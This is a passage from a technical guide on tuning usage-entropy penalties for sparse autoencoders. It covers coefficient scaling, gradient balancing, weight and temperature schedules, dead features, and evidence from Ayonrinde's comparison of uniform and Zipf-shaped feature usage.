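Suppose an SAE has 1,024 features, 16 of them active on each input. If the same 16 features fire every time and share the activity equally, the usage entropy is ln 16 = 2.77 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). If all 1,024 features are used equally, it is ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats. Full collapse and uniform use therefore differ by ln 64 = 4.16 nats.

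Suppose the reconstruction loss is 0.2, meaning that the SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. With a coefficient of 0.01, the 4.16 nats amount to about 0.04, a fifth of the reconstruction loss. With a coefficient of 1, they amount to about 4.2. The entropy term would then dominate, because an SAE that output the mean for every input would add only 0.8 to its reconstruction loss.

Other ways of writing the term change these figures.

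| Form of the usage term | Full collapse | Uniform use | Change in loss at a coefficient of 0.01 | Coefficient equivalent to 0.01 in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in nats | 2.77 | 6.93 | 0.042 | 0.01 |
| Entropy in bits | 4 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.0069 |
| Entropy divided by $\log m$ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.069 |
| Perplexity divided by $m$ | 0.016 | 1 | 0.010 | none |
| KL divergence to uniform, summed over 16 groups | 66.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.0006 |

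Perplexity has no fixed equivalent coefficient because its gradient depends on current usage. Morita divides perplexity by the number of codes, as in the fourth row. In this example, the gradient of that term is 1/64 of the entropy gradient when 16 features are in use and equal to it when all 1,024 are in use. Ramos and colleagues use the form in the last row for their binary codes. Each of the 16 collapsed groups contributes 4.16 nats, and summing the groups makes the total 16 times larger than averaging them would.

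Some terms called entropy are on a very different scale. The batch term of Cho and colleagues uses raw firing frequencies, so with 8,192 hidden units it can reach about 4,350, while the usage entropy of 8,192 features can't exceed 13 bits. Their default weight of $10^{-7}$ would have almost no effect if applied to usage entropy, even with the sign reversed.

The reconstruction loss varies at least as much. A squared error of 0.2 averaged over 512 coordinates becomes about 102 when summed. With a coefficient of 1, the entropy gap is 21 times the reconstruction loss if the error is averaged and 4% of it if the error is summed. Multiplying the activations by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100. Some code also sums the error over the batch, so doubling the batch size doubles the reconstruction loss but leaves the entropy of the batch average roughly unchanged.

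These differences are easy to miss because the Adam optimiser largely cancels any constant that multiplies the whole loss. Two codebases whose reconstruction losses differ by a factor of 512 can both train well at the same learning rate. The difference matters only when someone copies an entropy coefficient from one codebase to the other. Dividing the squared error by the variance of the activations makes the reconstruction loss independent of both width and scale.

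### A gap in the loss is not a push

Comparing the sizes of two loss terms shows how much there is to gain, but training depends on their gradients. If the code calculates usage from the activations left after TopK, a fully collapsed SAE gets no gradient from the entropy term, as shown in the previous section, so no coefficient can recover the missing 4.16 nats.

Softmax shares give silent features a gradient, but it is small. If the silent features in the example score 10 below the active ones, the gradient on each, summed over the batch, is only about $0.00003\lambda$, even though at $\lambda = 1$ the entropy gap is 21 times the reconstruction loss.

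Adam makes the coefficient matter less for silent features, whose only gradient comes from the penalty, because the rescaling described in the previous section mostly cancels it. With a steady gradient, the silent feature's encoder offset takes nearly a full step at $\lambda = 1$, 97% of one at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 22% at $\lambda = 0.0001$. For active features, the coefficient still sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction loss, because the rescaling also depends on their reconstruction gradient. A small coefficient may therefore be enough to move silent features while barely disturbing the others. This prediction comes from a calculation, and nobody seems to have tested it in an SAE.

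In Morita's image autoencoders, by contrast, a large perplexity term did little harm. The published loss adds this term with no coefficient. The term can vary by almost 1, and the 1,024-code model that made hard choices during training ended with a squared error of about 0.009. If the training loss also averages the error over pixels, the term's range was more than 100 times the final error, yet the model reconstructed images well. Once the average distribution is nearly uniform, the term has almost no gradient left, whatever its size. The plain-softmax model gave the term the same weight, so its much larger error came from how it selected codes.

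Volkov (2022), in *Homology-constrained vector quantization entropy regularizer*, found that simply aiming for higher codebook entropy destabilised the training of an image autoencoder with 128 codes. Volkov instead adjusted the spacing of the codes, using a term whose weight must be set separately for each kind of data to keep training numerically stable. The finding is weak evidence about a usage penalty, because the published formula normalises the numbers inside the quantised vectors and does not count how often the model selects each code. Volkov's plot also cuts off unstable values above 10, although the usage entropy of 128 codes can't exceed 4.85 nats.

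### Setting the weight from gradient norms

Ramos and colleagues avoid a fixed coefficient by recalculating the weight on every batch. If $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction loss, $L_{\text{KL}}$ the usage term and $Z$ the code layer, the weight is

$$\beta = r\,\frac{\|\nabla_Z L_{\text{rec}}\|}{\|\nabla_Z L_{\text{KL}}\|}.$$

The trainer chooses $r$, the ratio of the two gradient norms after weighting. Switching from nats to bits, or from summed to averaged error, changes the norms and $\beta$ together, so a given $r$ means the same thing in different codebases.

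The value $r = 1$ is also a dividing line. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two gradients. For a small step taken directly on $Z$, the two losses fall at rates proportional to

$$L_{\text{rec}}:\ 1 + r\cos\theta, \qquad L_{\text{KL}}:\ r + \cos\theta.$$

If $r$ is below 1, the first expression is always positive, so reconstruction improves even when the two gradients conflict. If $r$ is above 1, usage always becomes more even, but reconstruction gets worse whenever the conflict is strong enough. In practice the boundary is less sharp, because training changes the encoder's weights, not $Z$ directly.

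Balancing the norms amplifies noise when usage is already nearly even. An ordinary penalty's gradient shrinks as usage evens out, but here $\beta$ grows to compensate. The usage gradient is by then mostly chance variation between batches, and the method scales it up to a fixed fraction of the reconstruction gradient. In a collapsed SAE, the same scaling could help by enlarging a very small gradient. If the gradient is exactly zero, scaling can't help, and the formula divides by zero.

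### What the weight did to binary codes

The researchers tested this method on the grouped model from the previous section, a Gumbel autoencoder, named for the random noise it adds to the scores. They trained it on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, using several settings and random seeds, and measured the codes for those same images.

The runs fell into two bands, one with low usage entropy and one with high. Ramos and colleagues hypothesise that the weight caused the split, with lower values of $r$ favouring reconstruction and higher values favouring even usage. The dividing line at $r = 1$ would be one reason to expect two groups. But the published plots show entropy by method, not by value of $r$, so they can't confirm either idea.

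Four measures compare how well the codes preserved similarity between images.

| Measure | What it compares | In runs with higher entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Class overlap separation | Bits shared by images of the same digit, minus bits shared by images of different digits | Lower |
| Nearest-class impostor margin | The same, but against only the most similar other digit | Lower |
| Structure preservation | Rank correlation between pixel similarity and code overlap | Lower |
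| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Share of an image's 30 nearest codes that have the same digit label | Higher |

The first two results need not mean that information was lost, because even usage alone limits both measures. Suppose the ten digits are equally common and each of the 64 bits in a group is used equally often. Even if a bit fires for only one digit, it can fire on at most 10/64 of that digit's images. Two images of the same digit therefore share at most 16% of their active bits on average, and neither measure can exceed 0.16. A code that gave each digit its own bit in every group would score a perfect 1 on both measures, but its normalised entropy would be only 0.73.

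Structure preservation is better evidence of a real drawback. When usage is perfectly even, two images share a quarter of a bit on average, so at least three quarters of pairs share none and tie in the ranking. These ties limit the correlation between individual images to about 0.76, a much looser limit than 0.16. Nearest-neighbour accuracy depends on which codes overlap most, not on how large the overlap is. It rose with entropy for most methods in the study, and in its high-entropy runs the Gumbel autoencoder came close to the accuracy of raw pixels. So the more even codes were worse at preserving the overall pattern of distances but better at placing an image among others of the same digit.

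Even with the largest entropy weights, the Gumbel autoencoder's codes had lower entropy than random codes. The data alone do not impose this limit, because another model in the comparison, which learns by local competition between units and has no global loss, came close to random-code entropy and still preserved some similarity. The comparison used 1,000 small images and binary codes, so its numbers can't be used to choose a coefficient for a language-model SAE.

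### A large gain with two possible causes

The largest reported rise in usage comes from a vector quantiser for sequences of events, such as vehicle fault logs and hospital records. *DES-JEPA* (Math, Forstenhäusler and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) trains it on synthetic sequences from six families of random processes, which all share one codebook of 768 codes. Naive training used at most 10 codes. The final system had a perplexity of about 500, and each family used between 601 and 716 of the codes.

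That is a gain of at least 3.9 nats, nearly as large as the whole gap in the 1,024-feature example. But the final system used both a perplexity term and a procedure that resets unused codes to current encoder outputs, and Math and colleagues publish no run with either one removed. They also don't report the coefficient. They warn that the perplexity term discourages collapse only in aggregate and does not repair codes that have already gone out of use.

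The term's definition adds to the doubt, because it calculates perplexity from hard counts of which code is nearest to each encoder output, so the printed formula has no useful gradient. Training may have used a softer version that the description omits. If it didn't, the resets account for the entire gain. The published results fit either case, so the rise from 10 codes to 500 is not evidence for any particular strength of entropy penalty.

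### Tests on language-model activations

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a controlled test of a usage-entropy penalty in SAEs trained on language-model activations. Such a test would compare feature usage and reconstruction across otherwise identical SAEs trained with different coefficients, including zero.

The nearest comparison comes from Cho and colleagues, whose penalty lowers entropy. They trained binary autoencoders on four layers of Llama 3.2 1B, with weights of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ on both the entropy and covariance terms, then used the codes to compress the activations.

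| Layer | Storage at $10^{-7}$ | Storage at $10^{-9}$ | Squared error at $10^{-7}$ | Squared error at $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 141 MB | 170 MB | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 9 | 173 MB | 183 MB | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| 11 | 166 MB | 206 MB | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| 14 | 178 MB | 270 MB | 0.092 | 0.030 |

The smaller weights led to larger files in every layer, as expected if they left the codes with more entropy. Changing the weights by a factor of 100 changed the storage by only 6% to 52%, although these sizes include the autoencoder itself, which dilutes the difference. With the smaller weights, squared error fell in two layers and rose in the other two, while the direction of the reconstructed vectors was more accurate in all four. Both weights changed together, so the table does not isolate the effect of the entropy term. It suggests that weights differing by much less than a factor of ten would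 be hard to tell apart, and that the best weight for one layer may not suit another.

Late in training, the study's reconstruction loss was around 0.001 to 0.01, and the entropy was between 1 and 1,000. Multiplied by $10^{-7}$, the entropy term adds at most 0.0001 to the loss, a tenth of the smallest reconstruction loss, and often far less. Cho and colleagues nevertheless call the two terms balanced. In their synthetic tests, removing both penalties clearly raised the measured entropy, but the weights there were five to ten times larger than the defaults.

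In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) train a TopK SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole passage. They add auxiliary terms to the reconstruction loss to make the features more stable. Their main experiments test whether switching off language-specific features improves search across languages. They do not compare different weights for the auxiliary terms.

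### A tuning procedure

There is no tested value to start from, so a trainer has to find the coefficient by experiment, and the first run should set it to zero. Xie and colleagues measured balanced usage in sparse attention layers trained without a load-balancing loss, and they suggest that end-to-end training encourages a model to use every coordinate that lowers its loss. Simon and colleagues eliminated dead features in their language-model SAEs by trying several learning rates, but for many protein and image models even the best setting left most features dead. Centring the data and sweeping the learning rate should therefore come before adding an entropy term. The zero-coefficient run should also be repeated for each layer, because the same SAE setup had over 80% dead features in early layers of the protein model ESM3 and under 20% in later ones.

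If the baseline is collapsed, the next step is to log gradient norms. On the same batch, the trainer measures the gradients of the reconstruction loss and of the entropy term at a coefficient of 1, both with respect to the feature scores before TopK or ReLU. If the norms are 0.05 and 0.5, for example, a coefficient of 0.1 makes them equal, and coefficients of 0.01 and 0.001 make the entropy gradient 10% and 1% as large as the reconstruction gradient. The norms for silent features are worth recording separately, because active features can supply nearly all of the total. The ratio changes during training, so a single measurement at the start is not enough, and some trainers also change the coefficient over time.

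The sweep can then raise the ratio by factors of ten, from 1% to 100%, alongside the run at zero. Each setting needs several random seeds. With an L1 penalty, the entropy term may change L0, and the trainer then has to readjust the L1 weight to keep sparsity the same across runs. Finer steps make sense only between two coefficients that give clearly different results.

Reconstruction and usage have to be judged together on held-out data, with usage calculated from actual firings.

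| Effective number of features | Reconstruction error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The SAE was losing accuracy to collapse, and the term is helping |
| Rises | Rises | The term is forcing in features that fit the inputs poorly, so the coefficient is probably too large |
| Rises | Unchanged | The extra features add little to the reconstruction |
| Unchanged, but softmax entropy rises | Any | The term is changing the softmax shares without changing which features fire, so the temperature needs adjusting |
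| Unchanged, as is softmax entropy | Unchanged | The gradient is not reaching silent features, and a larger coefficient may not help |

The first pattern is the one to look for when the baseline has fully collapsed, because bringing in useful features should then lower the error unless the first $k$ principal components already explain nearly all the variance. Among coefficients that produce this pattern, the smallest that achieves most of the improvement is the safest choice, since perfectly even usage may not be desirable in itself. A published coefficient should come with the base of the logarithm, the measured ratio of gradient norms and how the code scales the squared error, so that others can convert it.

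## How do weight schedules change the penalty's effect?

An entropy coefficient that stays constant can still have a changing effect, because the gradients it competes with grow and shrink during training. At step $t$, the gradient with respect to the feature scores is

$$g(t) = g_{\text{rec}}(t) + \lambda_s(t)\,g_{\text{sp}}(t) + \lambda(t)\,g_{\text{use}}(t).$$

The three terms come from the reconstruction loss, the sparsity penalty and the entropy term, where $\lambda_s$ is the sparsity weight and $\lambda$ is the entropy coefficient. Adam rescales the sum, so the entropy term's effect at each step depends mainly on the size of its gradient relative to the other two.

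When a feature has not yet learned a useful direction, its reconstruction gradient averages about zero, so it keeps firing only if the entropy term raises its score more than the sparsity penalty lowers it. For a feature that already helps reconstruction, an entropy gradient that is large relative to the reconstruction gradient can change which inputs the feature fires on and worsen the fit.

These proportions can shift even when every weight is fixed. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains SAEs on medical text, penalises the squared deviation of L0 from a target. If the penalty is $(L_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, its gradient is 90 times larger when L0 is ten times the target than when L0 is 10% above it. An entropy term whose gradient is relatively negligible early in such a run could have one of the larger gradients by the end.

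### Three schedules compared

The numbers in this example are invented. The sparsity weight rises linearly over the first half of training and then stays fixed. The reconstruction gradient shrinks as the SAE improves. The "constant" plan never changes the entropy coefficient. The "early decay" plan lowers it linearly to zero by 25% of training. The "joint ramp" plan raises it in step with the sparsity weight.

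| Size of weighted gradient | 0% | 5% | 50% | 100% | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, all plans | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Sparsity, all plans | 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Entropy, constant | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Forced uniformity |
| Entropy, early decay | 0.06 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | Late collapse |
| Entropy, joint ramp | 0 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Early silencing |

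Under the constant schedule, the entropy gradient is twice the sparsity gradient at 5% of training but only a fifth of it from 50% onwards. If the gradients on an untrained feature have the same proportions, the feature has until 10% of training to learn something useful before the sparsity penalty's effect exceeds the entropy penalty's. Meanwhile, the entropy gradient grows from 6% to 20% of the reconstruction gradient, which creates the risk of forced uniformity.

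Early decay removes that risk but shortens the protected period to about 7% of training. The entropy term also disappears when the sparsity weight is only halfway to its final value, so if the second half of the ramp concentrates usage in fewer features, nothing counteracts it.

With a joint ramp, the entropy gradient is never more than a fifth of the sparsity gradient, so there is no period when the entropy term protects untrained features from the sparsity penalty. Both terms are weak at first, but a large shared mean or a high learning rate can also make features stop activating, and the entropy term does little to prevent this while its coefficient is near zero. The joint ramp also ends with the same risk of forcing uniform feature usage as the constant schedule.

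The example keeps the unweighted entropy gradient fixed. In a real run, this gradient shrinks as usage becomes more even, so the penalty is less likely to force uniform usage. A reasonable compromise is to keep the entropy coefficient constant until the sparsity weight has reached its maximum and usage has settled, then lower it slowly. Nobody seems to have compared these schedules in an SAE trained on a language model.

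### Why early mistakes last

Raising the entropy coefficient later does not undo an early loss of features. A penalty calculated from activations gives silent features no gradient. One based on softmax shares does, but that gradient can weaken during training because the active features keep learning and their scores may rise, widening the gap $\Delta$ between them and the silent feature. Under the earlier formula, producing the same gradient at a gap of 10 as at a gap of 5 takes a coefficient 74 times larger.

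By the time a silent feature fires again, other features may have learned the concept it could have represented, leaving it less reconstruction error to remove. The sparsity penalty is also at full strength by then.

A bug at Anthropic hints that helping all features early in training can be useful. The team was using ghost gradients, an extra training signal for dead features, and the bug marked every feature as dead for the first steps of training. When the team tested the fix, the training loss was lower with the bug. This is weak evidence, since the team saw little benefit from ghost gradients on larger models and soon revised its opinion of the method.

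### Sparsity warm-ups in practice

SAE trainers often start with a sparsity weight of zero and raise it gradually. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe in its Transformer Circuits Thread raises the L1 weight linearly over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 of the suggested 200,000 steps. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public set of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, also uses a linear rise over 10,000 steps. At 4,096 tokens per step, the rise takes about 41 million tokens, or roughly 1% of training for an SAE trained on 4 billion tokens.

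Under 1% of features were dead at the end of training with Anthropic's recipe, but the warm-up may not be the reason. A later recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread sets the initial weights so that roughly 10,000 features fire on each input, and Anthropic considers this initialisation important for avoiding dead features.

A warm-up long enough for common features may be too short for rare ones. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, show that the average decoder gradient of an isolated feature is proportional to how often it is active. Under plain gradient descent, a feature ten times rarer takes ten times as long to correct the same error. Adam narrows the difference, but in a simplified analysis with known feature activations, the ratio between the slowest and fastest learning times is still at least the square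 root of the ratio between the highest and lowest frequencies. If the frequencies of 16,384 features fall in proportion to 1/rank, that bound is 128. If the fastest-learned feature then takes 100 steps, the slowest takes at least 12,800, which is longer than either 10,000-step warm-up.

TopK SAEs have no sparsity weight to schedule, but a trainer can lower $k$ gradually. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* did this to counter the feedback loop described earlier, lowering $k$ from 100 to 15 over the first half of training so that every hidden unit had a good chance of being selected early on.

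Extra loss terms in a TopK SAE can also have a warm-up. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains pairs of TopK SAEs with a term that encourages sparse computation between their features, and raises that term's coefficient over the first 5% of steps. An entropy term could use the same schedule, but it would be weakest at the start, when many features may stop activating.

### A delayed start for adaptive weights

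Chaudhry and colleagues delay part of their penalty because there is a feedback loop in the AEN-SAE's adaptive L1 weights $w_i$. Under the published formula, these weights are highest for the least active features. If applied from the first step, they could permanently suppress a useful feature that started badly, before the encoder had learned when it should fire.

To prevent this, training begins with a weight of 1 for every feature and moves to the adaptive weights later:

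$$w_{i,\text{eff}}(t) = 1 + \rho(t)\,(w_i - 1), \qquad \rho(t) = \begin{cases} 0, & t < T_{\text{warmup}}, \\ \min\left(1, \dfrac{t - T_{\text{warmup}}}{T_{\text{ramp}}}\right), & t \ge T_{\text{warmup}}. \end{cases}$$

On Pythia 70M, $\rho$ stayed at zero for the first 4,000 of 25,000 steps and rose to 1 over the next 2,000. A feature with $w_i = 10$ therefore had an effective weight of 1 until step 4,000, 5.5 at step 5,000 and 10 from step 6,000.

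The delay also lets activations from the random start of training fade from the running average. How quickly they fade depends on the average's momentum $\beta$, and Chaudhry and colleagues recommend a delay of about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. That is 1,000 steps for $\beta = 0.999$ and 10,000 for $\beta = 0.9999$, but the Pythia sweep used 4,000 for both values. If activation levels stay constant, the first 1,000 steps contribute 3% of the average at step 4,000 when $\beta = 0.999$, and 21% when $\beta = 0.9999$. At the higher value, an unlucky start still noticeably affects a feature's average when the adaptive weights begin to apply. The sweep did not vary the delay, so it doesn't show whether 4,000 steps is a good choice.

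The adaptive weights suppress rarely active features, so starting them later protects those features. This reason for a delay does not apply to an entropy penalty, which increases the use of rarely active features. Starting it late would leave those features without its protection early in training.

### MinFire: forced firing for most of training

MinFire supports rare features for most of training and then stops. Vafaii and colleagues used it to strengthen a BatchTopK SAE, one of the baselines for their own method. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that keeps the highest scores across a batch, so L0 is fixed on average but varies between inputs. MinFire first reserves a place for each feature's strongest positive activation in the batch, then fills the remaining places as usual. Any feature with a positive score in the batch therefore fires at least once and gets a reconstruction gradient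 for both its encoder and its decoder.

Training used MinFire on every batch for the first 90% and ordinary BatchTopK for the last 10%. The data were synthetic, with 16,384 known features, and the SAE had the same width. In the table, a dead feature is one that never fired on any of a million test inputs. Recovery measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones, and F1 measures how accurately features detect the concepts they match. Both have a maximum of 1.

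| Measure, one random seed | Original BatchTopK | Recipe with MinFire |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 34.8 | 45.0 |
| Dead features | 1,577 (9.6%) | 504 (3.1%) |
| Recovery of true directions | 0.535 | 0.812 |
| Average F1, all concepts | 0.445 | 0.683 |
| Average F1, rarest quarter of concepts | 0.299 | 0.585 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison does not isolate MinFire's effect, because the new recipe also raised the target L0 from 35 to 45 and lowered the learning rate over the last 20% of training. In the same study, a JumpReLU SAE improved even more without MinFire. Its dead features fell from 8,069 to 367, and its recovery rose from 0.484 to 0.861. Its recipe used the same learning-rate decay and periodically reset inactive features. Some of the gain with MinFire may therefore come from the learning-rate decay.

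MinFire can also force usage to be too even. At the new target, a batch of 1,024 inputs has 46,080 places for active features. Reserving one place for each of the 16,384 features takes up to 36% of those places. The rarest concepts occur on 0.05% of inputs, so each is absent from about 60% of batches. In those batches, MinFire can make the matching feature fire on an input that does not contain the concept. Returning to the ordinary rule before training ends gives the SAE some time to correct this.

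### Temperature annealing

Temperature can also change the entropy term's effect without changing its coefficient. Autoencoders that select codes with Gumbel noise, such as those of Ramos and Morita, divide scores by a temperature $\tau$ before applying a softmax. Researchers often anneal the temperature, meaning they start with a high value, which gives soft mixtures, and gradually lower it so that the mixtures approach single choices.

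If the entropy term uses the same softmax, annealing weakens its push on silent features. With $p_0$ again the soft share of a typical feature, the total push on a feature that scores $\Delta$ below the others is

$$\lambda\,p_0\,\frac{\Delta}{\tau^2}\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}.$$

For a gap of 10, the values in units of $\lambda p_0$ are:

| Temperature | Push on the silent feature |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.054 |
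| 1 | 0.00045 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000008 |

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ from 5 to 0.5 reduces the penalty's push by a factor of more than 600,000, even though $\lambda$ stays the same. The push is strongest when $\tau$ is half the gap.

A high temperature also widens the mismatch between soft and hard usage. At $\tau = 5$, two features whose scores differ by 1 have shares that differ by only 22%. Annealing therefore starts at a high temperature, where the penalty can affect silent features, and ends at a low one, where soft usage matches hard usage. The penalty has to bring features into use before the temperature gets low.

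A trainer can avoid this deadline by calculating the entropy term from a softmax without the temperature, as Baevski and colleagues did in *wav2vec 2.0*. The coefficient then keeps the same meaning throughout annealing. But with a gap of 10, the push stays at 0.00045 even when the temperature is high.

### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the SAE moves at each step, so it determines how much each stage of a weight schedule affects training. In Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of training. Ignoring any warm-up, those steps contribute 11% of the learning rate summed over the run, and the last 10% of steps contribute only 3%. If the MinFire runs used the same linear decay, the SAE had little opportunity to collapse after MinFire ended. In that case, the low number of dead features is weak evidence that usage would have stayed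 spread out over longer training.

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) goes further and raises the sparsity weight over the whole of training, while the learning rate warms up for 500 steps and then follows a cosine curve down to zero. When the sparsity weight reaches 90% of its maximum, the learning rate is at about 3% of its peak. The sparsity weight averages only about a third of its final value over the run if each step is counted in proportion to its learning rate. This limits the damage strong sparsity can do late in training, but it also leaves the SAE barely adapted to the final sparsity weight.

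Lowering the learning rate may prevent further feature deaths, since Simon and colleagues found that a high rate can cause them. It also slows the recovery of features that are already dead, so a trainer who wants the entropy term to revive them should apply it before the learning rate starts to decay.

Introducing an entropy term partway through a run causes oversized updates to silent features. A silent feature has had no gradient for a long time, so Adam's estimate of its gradient size is close to zero. If the new term then supplies a constant gradient, the first step under Adam's default settings is about 3 times the learning rate, and step size rises to about 6.6 times the learning rate within a dozen steps. Ramping up the entropy coefficient hardly helps, because Adam cancels most of the change in scale.

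The LessWrong post *my best guess at the important tricks for training 1l saes* reports that temporarily cutting the learning rate after reinitialising dead features (resampling) improved SAEs trained on a one-layer language model. The learning rate drops to a tenth of its normal value and recovers over 1,000 steps. According to the post, the choice of resampling method mattered more than the cut. No published work has tested the cut with an entropy penalty.

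### What to log around each change

Dead-feature counts are too slow to show the effect of a change in weights. Chaudhry and colleagues count dead features over windows of 10,000 steps, and they introduced their adaptive weights between steps 4,000 and 6,000. A feature that fired at step 100 and never again would count as alive in the first window, so it would not be counted as dead until step 20,000 of a 25,000-step run.

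A faster method is to save a fixed set of held-out inputs and run the SAE on it just before the change, several times during the ramp, and again once the weight has settled. Each time, the trainer records:

- the sparsity weight, entropy coefficient, temperature and learning rate
- the norm of each weighted gradient, separately for active and silent features
- L0, reconstruction error and the effective number of features, calculated from firings
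- which features have fallen silent since the last check and which have started firing again
- how far each silent feature's highest score is below the level it needs to fire.

The last measurement can give early warning because a feature becomes harder to recover as its best score falls further below that level, even if the number of silent features stays the same.

Chaudhry and colleagues also log the gradient norm times the learning rate, divided by the norm of the weights, separately for the encoder and decoder. With Adam, the actual change in the weights is a better numerator because the optimiser rescales the gradient. For adaptive penalties, they track the shares of features whose penalty weights are at the upper and lower limits. A jump in the share at the upper limit would mean that many features now face the maximum penalty. Their printed formulas reverse the labels for these two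 shares.

A trainer can't tell from logs alone whether a new penalty weight caused a change or whether it would have happened anyway. To find out, the trainer can save a checkpoint, including the optimiser's state, just before changing the weight, then continue training from it twice on the same data and learning-rate schedule, once with the new weight and once with the old one. If the same features stop activating in both runs, the new weight did not cause them to stop.

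## Should features be used equally often?

Usage entropy is highest when every feature fires equally often. This is probably the wrong target for SAEs trained on language models, because some of the concepts that features should represent are much more common than others. Equal use does have advantages, though, and the penalty can be designed to favor a non-uniform distribution instead.

### What even use would gain

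A feature that never fires takes up memory and describes nothing. A feature that fires on every input reveals little about any particular one. Between these extremes, whether a feature with firing frequency $f$ is on or off carries at most

$$h(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

bits per input. For a fixed L0, the sum of these limits over the dictionary is largest when all frequencies are equal. With 1,024 features and an L0 of 4, it is about 38 bits for equal frequencies and 27 bits for frequencies proportional to 1/rank.

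Features reach these limits only if they fire independently. The calculation also does not account for whether the firings relate to the input, since a code that picks features at random reaches the higher limit too.

In vector quantisation, even use and accuracy can improve together. In Fang and colleagues' synthetic examples, moving the centre of the codebook onto the centre of the data cut the squared error from 1.19 to 0.05 and raised perplexity from 3.8 to 344.9. But these data were spread uniformly over a disk, so evenly placed codes covered similar amounts of data. When data are uneven, a quantiser can still even out usage by placing more codes where the data are dense, which usually lowers the error too. The equivalent in an SAE is to split a common concept among several features, which makes them harder to interpret.

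### What happens to common and rare concepts

The toy model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shows that a correct dictionary can have uneven usage. Their larger experiment had 50 concepts, with firing probabilities falling steadily from 34.5% to 5%. With the right L0, the SAE learned all 50 directions. An SAE that detects all 50 concepts perfectly has only about 45 effective features, because the concepts fire at different rates.

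Reaching 50 at the same L0 would require every feature to fire on about a fifth of inputs. About three quarters of the rarest feature's firings would then be false positives, and the most common feature would fail to fire on more than a third of the inputs that contain its concept.

The other way to satisfy the penalty is to split a common concept across several features. In code C, suppose feature 1 stands for a concept present in all four inputs. Features 6, 7 and 8 are unused. If they become copies of feature 1, and each of the four identical features fires on a different input, L0 and the reconstructions stay the same. Usage entropy rises from 2 bits to 3, the maximum, although the SAE has learned nothing new. In general, dividing a feature with usage share $q$ into $n$ equally used copies raises usage entropy by $q\log n$.

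Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2R* that ordinary sparsity rules already encourage a related kind of splitting. With absorption, one fewer feature is active on each affected input, but the general concept is left scattered over several features.

Jin and colleagues propose a penalty that adds up the length of each feature's vector of activations over a batch, $\sqrt{\sum_b z_{bj}^2}$, for features with similar decoder directions. With activations of 1, feature 1 in code C has a length of 2, while the four copies have a total length of 4. The penalty therefore discourages the split that an entropy penalty rewards. They limit it to similar directions because, they warn, applying it to unrelated features would make distinct concepts merge.

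### Ayonrinde's test of uniform and Zipf-shaped usage

The closest thing to a direct test in SAEs is now two years old. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features of SAEs released by Gao and colleagues from most to least frequent. The frequencies followed a Zipf curve, the kind of curve that also describes word frequencies in English:

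$$f_{(i)} \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}},$$

where $i$ is the rank. The curve fitted with an $R^2$ of 0.982, and of 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. Beyond about rank 20,000, features fired less often than the curve predicts.

Ayonrinde interprets this shortfall as underuse, caused by the feedback loop that keeps rarely updated features rarely used. The drop began near rank 3,000 at initialisation and near rank 24,000 after training, so training seems to bring more features onto the curve. But the shortfall shows underuse only if the rarest concepts also follow a Zipf curve, and their true frequencies could fall faster than that.

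Training may also have produced part of the curve. Ayonrinde suggests that the same loop makes features with high early activations more common. *Features that Make a Difference* compared training methods at the same L0 and found that the median firing frequency differed more than fourfold between them, which also suggests that feature frequencies don't depend only on concept frequencies.

TopK activates the highest-scoring features for each token. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice rule instead activates each feature on the tokens in the batch where that feature scores highest. The trainer decides in advance how many tokens each feature gets. In the uniform version, every feature gets the same number, while in the Zipf version, lower-ranked features get fewer.

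These allocations differ greatly. Ayonrinde used batches of 1,536 tokens, with 0.8% of features active per token, and found $\alpha \approx 1$ and $\beta \approx 6.8$ for SAEs on activations of this size. For 6,144 features, the uniform rule gives each feature about 12 tokens per batch, while the Zipf rule gives the most common feature about 1,430 tokens and the rarest one token.

The SAEs were for layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The Zipf version beat the uniform version by more than 10% in loss recovered, which measures how much of the language model's prediction performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. This is good evidence that forcing features to be used equally often is harmful, because both versions had the same number of firings and differed only in how those firings were distributed across features.

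Ayonrinde's result is weaker evidence that a Zipf curve is the best target. Ayonrinde took the curve from SAEs whose feature usage training had already shaped, and compared it only with a uniform allocation. Feature Choice was also designed for fine-tuning SAEs trained under another rule. If the uniform runs started from such SAEs, they had to undo uneven feature usage that the Zipf runs could keep.

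**A loss for dying features.** The stage before fine-tuning uses Mutual Choice, an activation rule much like BatchTopK. Ayonrinde trained these SAEs with the AuxK loss and a new loss called aux_zipf_loss. The new loss applies to "dying" features, which are among the rarest 25% and fire less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts for their rank. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is what the SAE failed to reconstruct, and $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of that error from the highest-scoring dying features, the loss is

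$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zipf}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2.$$

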